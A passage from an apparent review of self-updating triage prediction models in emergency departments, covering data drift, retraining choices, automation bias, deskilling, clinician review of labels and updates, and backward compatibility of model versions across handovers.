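At the general hospital, the unchanged model's bed error reached 13.1 in the worst quarter. Anyone who monitored only AUROC would have concluded that the model was improving, because its AUROC rose from 0.860 in the training period to an average of 0.875 over the following six years. At the children's hospital, the model retrained every three years had the same AUROC as the one retrained weekly but more than twice the bed error.

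AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same when a hospital begins to admit more patients of every kind. But the predicted risks are then too low, and the shortfall adds up over a day's patients.

The unchanged model's AUROC eventually fell at the children's hospital, from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but the bed error almost quadrupled over the same period. Because so much of the decline was in calibration, recalibrating the old model might have corrected a good part of it, though neither paper reports testing this.

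### A sudden change

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, studied a much faster change at Southampton General Hospital in England. They trained a model to predict adult admissions using 40,309 emergency visits starting in April 2019. Its AUROC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 test visits before the national lockdown of 23 March 2020 to 0.826 on 4,726 visits from then until the end of April.

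That is a small drop given how much the patients changed. Far fewer people walked in, injuries became rarer, and those who did come were older and more likely to be admitted. AUROC did not change significantly in the first weeks of March, although the patients had already begun to differ. Average precision, which reflects the share of flagged patients who are admitted, rose even though the model had not improved, because more of the patients were being admitted and a flag was therefore more likely to be right. With the cut-off set to catch 75% of admissions, the model gave more false alarms than before.

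At first, the hospital's software had no complaint code for covid-19, so staff often recorded something vague, such as "unwell adult", and put the specific symptoms in another field. Once a hospital adds the new code, a model trained earlier treats it as missing information. Retraining would let the model use the code, but only after enough patients had received it and their outcomes were known.

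Duckworth and colleagues propose tracking how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. The contribution of breathing rate peaked in December 2019, perhaps because of influenza, and again in March 2020. They argue that if a model's accuracy falls while these contributions stay the same, the cause is probably concept drift. They could not test for concept drift formally, so it is unclear how much of the drop in AUROC came from changes in the patients and how much from changes in admission decisions.

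### What the replays leave out

The Western Australian results are good evidence that admission models go out of date and that retraining helps, but they are weaker evidence about triage. A bed forecast can have the right total even if the model overstates the risk for ten patients and understates it for ten others, because the errors cancel. In triage, the patients whose risk is understated wait too long.

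Both studies also replayed existing records. No nurse saw the predictions, so the model never changed anyone's care and no feedback loop could appear. In a working triage tool, some of the gap between prediction and outcome would come from the tool's own effect on outcomes, which also formally counts as concept drift. A retraining schedule that worked well in the replay would retrain the model on those altered outcomes.

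### Forgotten conditions and passing surges

Retraining on recent data can erase what a model has learned about rare conditions, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting* when it is severe. Suppose a dangerous condition accounts for one in 10,000 visits to a department with 75,000 visits a year. The department would see seven or eight cases a year, and none in more than half of all months. A model rebuilt each month from only that month's records would usually have no examples to learn from.

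How much a model forgets when it is updated incrementally depends on its type. In logistic regression, updating on a patient who lacks a particular sign does not change that sign's weight, so the weight can persist through a long gap between cases. In a neural network, many features share the same weights, so updating on a thousand ordinary patients can change the score of a patient with a rare presentation, even if none of the thousand had it.

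Neither Western Australian study measured performance on rare conditions. The general hospital's model kept all its old data, which protects against forgetting, so that study could not have shown much forgetting. Average performance across all patients would hardly change if a model could no longer detect such a rare condition.

A temporary surge creates the opposite hazard, because the model learns too much from recent events. Suppose a hospital normally admits 50% of its breathless patients, but the figure rises to 70% for one quarter, perhaps because of a severe influenza season. The table shows three models' predictions, assuming equal numbers of breathless patients in each quarter and two years of data before the rise.

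| Training data | During the jump (true rate 70%) | Next quarter, if the rate returns to 50% | Next quarter, if it stays at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Latest quarter only | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| All quarters so far | 50% | 52% | 52% |

If the surge is temporary, the model that uses only the latest quarter is wrong during the surge, because its training data do not yet include it, and wrong again afterward, because it predicts that the surge will continue. The locked model is wrong only during the surge. If the change is permanent, the locked model stays wrong, the latest-quarter model recovers in three months, and the model that keeps everything would still predict only 60% two years later. The outcome records from the quarter of the jump look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing the cause, such as a flu season or a new admission policy,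 which the training data may not contain.

### Predictions that change from one version to the next

Retraining can also change a patient's prediction when nothing about the patient has changed. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) examined this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using four public datasets on type 1 diabetes in the United States. A logistic regression used glucose sensor readings and other data on 496 people under 20 to predict which weeks would include more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar, a task very different from triage.

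They divided each dataset into six batches by date and compared four approaches: no retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on all past data, and retraining on a random sample of past data about the size of one batch. The columns on the right show the gap between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks the model caught. Arbitrariness is how often models trained on different random resamples of the same data disagree about a case.

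| Training data | AUROC | Arbitrariness | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by carer's education | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

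The most informative comparison is with the random sample, which was no larger than a typical batch yet produced a model as accurate as the one trained on everything. The latest-batch model therefore did poorly because of which data it used, rather than how little. Each participant belonged to only one batch, and batches averaged roughly 17 to 30 participants, so the latest-batch model learned from very few people. A month of emergency visits would include thousands, so using only recent data might reduce accuracy much less.

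Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently made the model less fair. Their figures support this for age and, compared with using all past data, to some extent for education and income, but contradict it for sex, where the latest-batch model had the smallest gap of the four models. Never retraining was no safer for fairness, since it produced the largest gaps by sex and education.

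Up to 7% of predictions flipped between low and high risk from one retraining to the next. Predictions were more often unstable for older children than younger ones (4.2% versus 1.3%) and for lower-income than higher-income households (5.4% versus 3.6%). These gaps are uncertain because there were so few participants, but overall accuracy would not have revealed them. The model could also withhold predictions for unusual cases, which would then go to a clinician. It withheld them more often for children from poorer and less educated households, who would therefore get less help from the tool. The study lists forgetting as a risk but did not measure it.

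*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used 78,475 emergency visits to one American hospital to predict admission three hours after arrival. Among patients without laboratory results, ordinary retraining reversed 4.0% of the pairs that the old model had ranked correctly. It also corrected 11.1% of the pairs the old model had ranked wrongly, so much of the reshuffling was useful.

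An update that added laboratory results as an input had the larger effect. Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

| | Ordinary retraining | Laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| All admitted patients flagged | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results flagged | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The update improved the overall figures and calibration among untested patients, but the updated model flagged far fewer of the untested patients who were later admitted. Most of this loss arose because the model learned that untested patients were less likely to be admitted, which was true on average. At a second hospital, the share of later-admitted untested patients who were flagged fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Reserving the same share of alerts for untested patients as before the update almost fully restored their rate at both hospitals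 and barely reduced the total number of admitted patients flagged.

In triage, this effect could reinforce itself. A low score could leave a patient waiting, the wait would delay the blood test, and the missing result would keep the score low. Siddappa and colleagues used past records, so they could not observe such a loop.

### How far back to train

The length of the training window (how far back the records go) affects drift and feedback in opposite ways. Suppose a new admission policy and a new triage model both began six months ago, and the number of visits is steady.

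| Training window | Records made under the new policy | Records the model may have influenced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 10% | 10% |

Training on only a short window of recent records discards those made under the old policy, which helps the model adapt. But those are also the only records from before the model was in use, and losing them is why refitting to recent data did badly when Adam and colleagues simulated a feedback loop.

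How often a model retrains is a separate choice from how much past data it uses. A hospital could retrain every month on five years of records, which would keep rare conditions and unaffected labels in the data, but the model would adapt slowly to a new policy. Giving recent visits more weight would help it adapt faster but would partly bring back the problem of the short window.

Another possibility is to keep recent records but drop those that the model has probably altered. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that this may reduce the contamination. However, a triage model changes care most for the patients it flags, so dropping their records would leave too few of the sickest patients in the training set. A model trained on that set could learn that these patients' symptoms are less dangerous than they are.

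## What is lost when clinicians do not review cases, labels or updates

A clinician who reads a patient's notes can sometimes tell whether a particular record is misleading, which no choice of training window can show. A nurse who looks at the patient may see that a score is wrong before it does any harm. Case review, label review and release review catch different errors, so keeping one does not make up for dropping the others.

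### What each review can catch

Of the three kinds of review, only case review can help the patient at the desk. A nurse can notice that someone looks grey or cannot finish a sentence, signs the database may have no field for. A nurse can also doubt a measurement. Pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin and can miss a dangerously low level, as *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* points out. The model receives only the reassuring number, while the nurse can also see the patient struggling to breathe. But nurses meet patients one at a time, so they may not notice that the model underestimates the urgency of everyone with a certain complaint.

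Label review happens too late to help the patient, but it can keep a misleading outcome out of the training data. The man with the swollen throat had no serious outcome on record, but a doctor who read his notes would see that he was given adrenaline and could not have waited. Reviewers cannot identify a heart attack that nobody tested for.

Clinicians who review an update before release can find faults that appear only across many patients. The update that Siddappa and colleagues studied improved overall accuracy but missed more of the untested patients. Reading charts one by one would not have exposed the problem, because every label could have been right and every score plausible. Automatic tests can also find this kind of fault, but only in groups that someone chose to compare, and emergency physicians are well placed to choose them. Small groups are still hard to test, because if a group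 makes up 2% of patients, a test set of 300 will contain only about six of them.

### One patient in two systems

A man of 58 arrives with mild chest pain and normal vital signs. The model gives him a low score and recommends level 4.

Without review, the software assigns level 4 by itself. The man gives up waiting and has a heart attack at home, and another hospital treats him. His label is 0, like that of the earlier patient who walked out. That night's update slightly lowers the scores of patients like him, and the new version goes into use in the morning.

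In a system with all three reviews, the nurse sees that a patient is sweating and moves him to level 2. A blood test shows a heart attack, and doctors reopen the artery. If he then recovers on an ordinary ward, his critical care label is still 0, so good case review has produced a misleading label. The label reviewer reads the notes and records that he needed care within minutes. Before the next release, physicians compare the new version of the model with the current one on past patients with chest pain and check whether it moves any dangerous cases to a less urgent level.

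A busy nurse might accept level 4, and the man would come to harm. A label reviewer who saw "chest pain, left before being seen" could still look for a record of him elsewhere or keep the visit out of the training data. If the other two reviews have failed, release review is the weakest protection, because the physicians would be testing the new version against labels that count men like him as safe.

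### How a wrong score affects the person checking it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice. A triage nurse makes an omission error by leaving a deteriorating patient in the queue because no alert appeared, and a commission error by lowering a patient's priority because of a wrong recommendation.

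The largest experiment described here used deliberately biased models. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases alone and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. Half the participants also saw images meant to explain the predictions.

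Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model's predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. If an update turned the standard model into the biased one, accuracy would fall by about 14 points. On these figures, the tool would lower accuracy overall once more than about a fifth of cases received biased predictions.

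A system could instead withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same illness. The table shows their treatment decisions in the conditions where the model was likely to mislead them.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
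|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not change how often needed treatments were missed. The participants had confirmed that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient, yet they may have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. A blank triage score could have the same effect. Clinicians who had used such tools before missed only slightly more treatments than they did without a prediction tool, but they were also more likely than the other participants to be physicians.

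Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's suggestions on six cases. Physicians given unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%, and those given suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases scored 73.3%. No group worked without suggestions, so some of that gap may be because the second group received less correct help, rather than because the errors misled them.

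*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians, tested warnings as a remedy. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each suggestion, a traffic-light rating produced by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For triage, a hospital would need a second source of predictions that did not share the first one's faults, which rules out a model trained on the same misleading labels.

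All of these experiments used written cases, and none tested triage nurses. Automation bias may be weaker in real work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Those four all had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with nothing at stake. But triage nurses have little chance to check a score. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that they have three to five minutes per patient, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to advice that is harder to verify.

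### Why an override is not an independent check

Two independent judgements miss far fewer patients than one. Suppose a model gives too low a priority to 10% of critically ill patients. In the Kaiser data, nurses had missed about 34% of patients who later had a critical intervention. If the model and nurses made their mistakes independently and either could raise the priority, they would together miss 3.4%. If half of the nurses who would have caught the model's error accepted its recommendation instead, the share missed would rise to 6.7%, even though the model's accuracy had not changed. In practice, the model and nurses also make some of the same mistakes, because both rely on the same vital signs.

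The nurse can form a judgement independently of the software by entering a triage level before seeing the software's. Researchers use this order to measure automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw a model's answer. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer 67 times, 29 times correctly and 38 times wrongly. Wrong changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth than those made without it.

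People can therefore still change a judgement after recording it, and sometimes they should, because the second look is often useful. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8, or 9.6 among students. But the hospital would still have a record of the nurse's judgement before seeing the score, which it could compare with the model's.

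The distinction matters more when the software trains on the final levels. If a nurse accepts a recommendation, the record mostly repeats the model's output, so in Taori and Hashimoto's terms it is a label the model produced itself, even though a nurse's name is on it. An override contains new information, but not only about the patient. For example, a nurse may choose level 3 because every bed for level 2 is full, and a model trained on that choice would learn about bed availability.

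Overrides can also carry staff bias into the model. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups need level 2, but the model recommends level 3 for everyone. Nurses correct all of these errors in group A but only 60% in group B, perhaps because they take group B's pain less seriously. A model trained on the final levels learns that 10% of group A and 6% of group B need level 2. Its recommendations then reflect this gap, and each time nurses accept one, they add a record that supports it.

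None of the studies discussed here trained a triage model on overrides, so the size of this effect is unknown, but the bias is plausible. Kaiser's nurses under-triaged Black patients more often than White patients, and *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites an analysis of 3.5 million emergency visits in which Black patients received less follow-up than White patients with identical readings.

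### Loss of skill

Case review also depends on nurses being able to triage without the software. The main evidence that clinicians can lose such a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using software to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

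The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change. Zhou (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary from the American College of Gastroenterology, that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.

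A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before using the software and 30.0% afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may fall while doctors keep switching between assisted and unassisted work, then recover once they stop using the software. Some doctors did few colonoscopies in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

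These results apply only loosely to triage. Spotting a growth on a screen is a visual search, while a triage nurse asks questions and combines the answers with measurements. The temporary effect may still matter, because nurses who regularly use the tool would have to judge unaided when an update had gone wrong or the software was down. They might also get less practice than the Polish doctors, who worked without the software on some days. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine Shanghai emergency departments who had used a triage tool for at least three months, but it measured their willingness to use the tool, not their skill without it.

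### The case against more review

Clinicians are not a reliable standard either. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage level as physicians for 53.1% of about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians for 76.1% and another chatbot, Grok 3, for 47.0%. These results make it hard to assume that a nurse's correction is an improvement, although physicians' ratings are not outcomes. At Yale, nurses who mostly disagreed with TriageGO did worse than the software alone.

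Review also takes staff away from patients, and longer waits cause harm too. This is a good reason not to make clinicians approve everything, but a weaker reason to drop review altogether, since the nurse assesses each patient anyway and updates need review only when a new version is released. Most of the extra time goes to label review, where the hospital can choose how many records to read.

### Every visit or a sample

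If six (3%) of a department's 200 daily visits end in death or critical care, it could review the labels of all 200 visits, or only those six plus ten chosen at random from the other 194. Published times for two tasks other than label review give a rough range for how long each review might take. Jabbour and colleagues told participants in the 2025 experiment to expect about 20 minutes for nine cases, or 2.2 minutes each. In a trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes, physicians needed about nine minutes for a full diagnostic exercise.

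| | Every visit | Serious events plus ten others |
|---|---|---|
| Labels reviewed per day | 200 | 16 |
| Time at 2.2 minutes each | 7.4 hours | 36 minutes |
| Time at 9 minutes each | 30 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Wrong labels on recorded serious events | All seen | All seen |
| Fault in 1 in 50 visits, no serious event recorded | Four seen per day | One seen every 5 days |
| Fault in 1 in 1,000 visits, no serious event recorded | One seen every 5 days | One seen about every 100 days |

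The sample is small enough for clinicians to review and would reveal a common fault within a week or two. It would often miss rare faults among patients who seemed to do well, such as the man who was treated for a heart attack at another hospital. The department would be more likely to find these faults if it drew more of the ten cases from patients who left without being seen or who went home after being given a low priority.

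Reviewing a sample of cases can show whether the labels are good enough to train on. It can also reveal patterns of error that someone can correct for all patients at once, for example by no longer coding people who walk out as safe discharges. It cannot clean the training data, because about 95% of the wrong labels on ordinary visits are never read.

The results need weighting because the reviewers read every serious case but few of the others. In a 30-day month they would read 180 serious cases and 300 of the other 5,820. If they found 18 wrong labels among the serious cases and 6 among the others, the raw error rate would be 5%. But each of the 300 other cases represents 19.4 visits, so the estimate for the month is 18 + 6 × 19.4, or about 134 wrong labels in 6,000 visits (2.2%). Most of that estimate comes from only six errors, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to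 270.

These calculations assume that reviewers notice the errors they are shown. When few labels are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right, and one who is there mainly to satisfy a legal duty of oversight has little reason to look harder. Reviewing 200 records a day probably makes reviewers miss more errors. A hospital can test its reviewers as the experimenters did, by mixing in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

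## Handover failures between teams, shifts and model versions

A triage nurse who checks a score is usually responsible for the patient for only a few minutes. A paramedic may have brought the patient in, and a new shift and then a ward team may take over later. Each team relies on the previous one for important information about the patient, and some of it gets lost. A continuously learning model can make this worse, because it may have changed since it scored the patient.

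### What gets lost between teams

AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* defines clinical handover as the transfer of information about a patient, together with authority and responsibility for their care. Shift-change handovers happen at fixed times, whether or not the patient's condition has changed. Patients usually move to a ward after their needs change, and an entirely new team takes over.

When an ambulance arrives, the paramedic tells the triage nurse what happened and what treatment the patient has had. If the paramedic gave oxygen but forgets to mention it, the nurse may measure a normal blood oxygen level, and the software would then score the patient as if they were breathing well unaided. There is little research on this handover. AHRQ's patient safety website, PSNet, summarises a systematic review that makes only a conditional recommendation for a standard handover between ambulance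 crews and trauma teams.

*Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) reviews what goes wrong when emergency patients move to a ward. Staff may leave out how ill the patient was before treatment, or fail to agree who will act on a pending test result. In a small audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality*, only two of 13 questionnaires about emergency handovers (15.4%) mentioned pending tests.

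The harm these losses cause is hard to estimate because a poor handover is usually one of several failures. AHRQ cites an estimate that communication failures of all kinds contributed to 30% of malpractice claims in the United States and more than 1,700 deaths over five years.

### The I-PASS studies

The best evidence that better handover prevents harm comes from I-PASS, a method that gives every handover the same five parts. These are illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS among trainee doctors in the children's departments of nine hospitals. The hospitals also ran training sessions, had senior doctors observe handovers, and campaigned to keep the method in use. The study compared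 admissions before and after the program began, 10,740 in total.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements over the same months could explain part of the drop. But non-preventable events hardly changed, and they probably would have fallen too if the patients had been less ill or the researchers had counted less carefully.

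Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the method to 32 hospitals and several specialties. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always included all five parts rose from 20% to 66%, and harm that the trainees blamed on handovers fell by 47%. The fall in harm is weaker evidence because the trainees reported it themselves and knew about the programme. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although statisticians with no connection to the company did the analysis.

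AHRQ found two randomised trials of the I-PASS handover method, and neither showed a significant effect on patients' outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found better handovers for 18 months but no significant change in outcomes such as readmission. AHRQ still has moderate confidence in the method, partly because these outcomes are much less sensitive measures than a direct count of errors. Nearly all the evidence concerns doctors handing over to other doctors on the same unit of a teaching hospital. It doesn't cover a triage nurse handing over a waiting room full of patients scored by software.

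### Scores that outlive their version

The failures below are plausible, given how handovers fail and how the software works, but none of the studies cited here recorded them with a self-updating triage model.

Suppose a new version with a lower cut-off for level 2 goes live at 19:00, just as the shift changes.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at | 18:50 | 19:10 |
| Version | Old | New |
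| Predicted risk | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Cut-off for level 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Recommended level | 3 | 2 |

If both versions are well calibrated, the first patient is at higher risk but has the lower priority. The incoming nurse sees only the levels and has no reason to suspect this. If the time and version appeared beside each score, the nurse could see that the two levels came from different rules. The department could also rescore everyone in the waiting room whenever the version changes, but some patients would then lose their place in the queue even though nothing about them had changed.

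A score also goes out of date when the patient's condition changes. The 74-year-old woman with a risk of 0.20 might be breathing much faster four hours later, when the outgoing nurse hands her over as "level 3". A fresh score would help her, but it could mislead staff about a patient who has already had treatment. Kshatri gives the example of a patient with sepsis whose blood pressure is low on arrival but, after fluids, normal by the time they reach the ward. A model trained on measurements at arrival might give this patient a low risk score because the fluids have raised their blood pressure. The next team needs both the first and latest measurements, and needs to know which the score is based on.

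An early low-urgency score can also influence every team that follows. Kshatri describes *diagnostic momentum*, in which a provisional diagnosis gains acceptance as it passes from team to team without new evidence. For example, a label of "gastritis" can hide a heart attack. If the software gave the patient level 4 and the nurse accepted it, the ward doctor may count the score and the nurse's decision as two independent reassuring opinions, even though automation bias may have led the nurse to agree with the software.

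### Why a better model can make the team worse

People who work with software learn where it tends to be wrong, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with online workers who played a game. Software labelled objects as defective or not, and the player could either accept each label or get the right answer another way, which earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

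The software was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its answer would break even. To earn money, players had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares. An update after 75 of the 150 rounds raised its accuracy to 85%. For some players, the remaining errors were all of a kind they already knew, such as small blue squares. For others, the new version made errors on objects that the old one had labelled correctly. Updates without new errors improved results, but players who faced new errors did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate software, because they had to learn the new version's weak points.

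Under these rewards, the loss could be large. A player who has learned to avoid blue squares and accept the other 80 labels earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents per 100 objects. Suppose the new version is wrong on only 15 objects, none of them blue squares. A player who keeps the old habit would accept 65 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, earning 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, compared with 100 cents for accepting every label.

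The effect might be smaller in triage because a nurse can look at the patient, whereas Bansal and colleagues generated the correct answers at random so that no player could become an expert. But it might also be larger, because players saw the result of every decision immediately and nurses do not.

### Counting the errors that are new

Bansal and colleagues propose a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 93, but the new one gets only 85 of those 90 right. The compatibility score is 85/90, or about 94%.

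That is close to the lowest compatibility possible with these accuracies, even though it sounds high. The old version made only ten errors, so even if the new one corrects all of them, at least 83 of its 93 right answers must be cases the old version also got right. Compatibility therefore cannot fall below 83/90, or about 92%.

Suppose a triage model makes ten errors per 100 patients, and nurses have learned to catch 80% of them, so two get past. A new version makes only seven errors, but five of them are new. If the nurses catch 80% of the two old errors and none of the new ones, an average of 5.4 errors will get past them. The model's accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but the combined accuracy of the model and nurses falls from 98% to 94.6%. The nurses would have to catch about two-thirds of the new errors for the team to do as well as before.

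Ordinary training doesn't prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained two models to predict death in hospital, one on data from 200 intensive care patients and the other on data from 5,000. With logistic regression, AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 0.40. With a neural network, AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.84 and compatibility was 0.76. Nightly updates would add far less data, so they would probably cause much less disruption. But *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* found that new errors can appear even when the kind of data stays the same, because training is partly random. Training on large, noisy datasets often reduced compatibility even as accuracy rose, and the new errors tended to follow the pattern of the noise. In triage, new errors might therefore be most common among patients with misleading labels.

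Developers can penalise new errors during training by using a modified loss:

L_c = L + λ × D

L is the ordinary loss. D is zero except on cases the old version got right, where it equals L, so mistakes on those cases add more to the total loss. A larger λ gives compatibility more weight. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

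However, "right" here means that the prediction matches the recorded outcome. If the old version gave a low score to the man with the swollen throat, who went home after adrenaline, that score would count as correct, and the extra penalty would help preserve the mistake.

### Compatibility when the model ranks patients

The compatibility score depends on the cut-offs, which is a drawback for software that ranks a queue. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) shows that two versions can both rank every patient perfectly and still have a compatibility score of 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on where the new cut-off lies. The paper proposes using *rank-based compatibility* instead, which is based on the same pairs of patients as the AUROC. It is the share of pairs the old version ordered correctly that the new version also orders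 correctly.

In one example with 30 pairs, the old version orders 26 correctly and the new version orders 28 correctly. The new version gets one of those 26 wrong, so its rank-based compatibility with the old version is 25/26, or 96%.

The researchers tested the measure on records of 8,577 intensive care patients, again predicting death in hospital. They used 1,000 patients to build the original model, 5,000 to build the updates and 2,577 to test them, and repeated the process 40 times. One method chose the best of 150 ordinary updates, while the other also rewarded agreement with the original model's correct rankings during training. With equal weight on compatibility and accuracy, rank-based compatibility was 0.947 with the first method and 0.966 with the second, which means the share of correctly ordered pairs that the update reversed fell from 5.3% to 3.4%. The second method's AUROC was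 0.009 lower, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 0.030 lower to 0.011 higher).

Ötles and colleagues did not test the updates with clinicians, and they acknowledge that no one knows what level of compatibility is good enough. The ordinary retraining that Siddappa and colleagues studied scored 0.96 on this measure among patients without laboratory results, but it is unknown whether nurses would notice a change of that size. The measure also gives every pair equal weight, so the score could be high even if most of the reversed pairs involved one dangerous condition.

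### Outcomes that never reach the nurse

Players in the experiment could relearn the software's faults because they saw the result of every decision. A triage nurse usually sends the patient on and hears nothing more unless a colleague mentions the case or someone complains. The software may receive a label for almost every visit, but it lacks the context that a nurse could use to recognise a misleading one.

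Suppose a nurse triages 40 patients per shift and learns the outcome for one in 20. If an update introduces an error that affects one patient in 100, the nurse will triage about two affected patients every five shifts but learn the outcome for only about one every 50 shifts. If the model updates every night, dozens of newer versions will have replaced the faulty one by then.

A hospital could regularly send nurses a list of what happened to their patients, as Johns Hopkins already does for nursing leaders and quality staff. If the list included only low-priority patients who later became seriously ill, nurses would see every patient they had rated too low but none they had rated too high, and might start to over-triage. A random sample of patients from every triage level would give a fairer picture, with the serious cases added and labelled as additions.

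### Who controls the software

Staff also need to know when the software changes. Ötles and colleagues mention two clinical models that developers have updated. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center updates its prostate cancer models once a year, and Epic changed a sepsis model used by tens of thousands of clinicians after reports that it performed poorly. Managers can explain a yearly update at a staff meeting, but if a model changed every day, hardly anyone would read the daily notices. It would help to release fewer updates and to send notices only for those that change the triage levels of many patients or of any high-risk group. Nurses can't tell from a rise in AUROC which patients to watch, so a useful notice would describe the changes in triage levels, for example "more breathless patients over 70 will now get level 2".

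At each handover, someone on the incoming shift needs to take over the authority to stop using the model. If a charge nurse, who runs the department during a shift, notices at three in the morning that patients with chest pain keep getting level 4, waiting for the manufacturer's office to open could be dangerous. The nurse should be able to hide the recommendations immediately and leave engineers to restore an earlier version later. The outgoing charge nurse also has to tell the next one that the software is off and why. Otherwise someone may switch it back on, thinking it has crashed.

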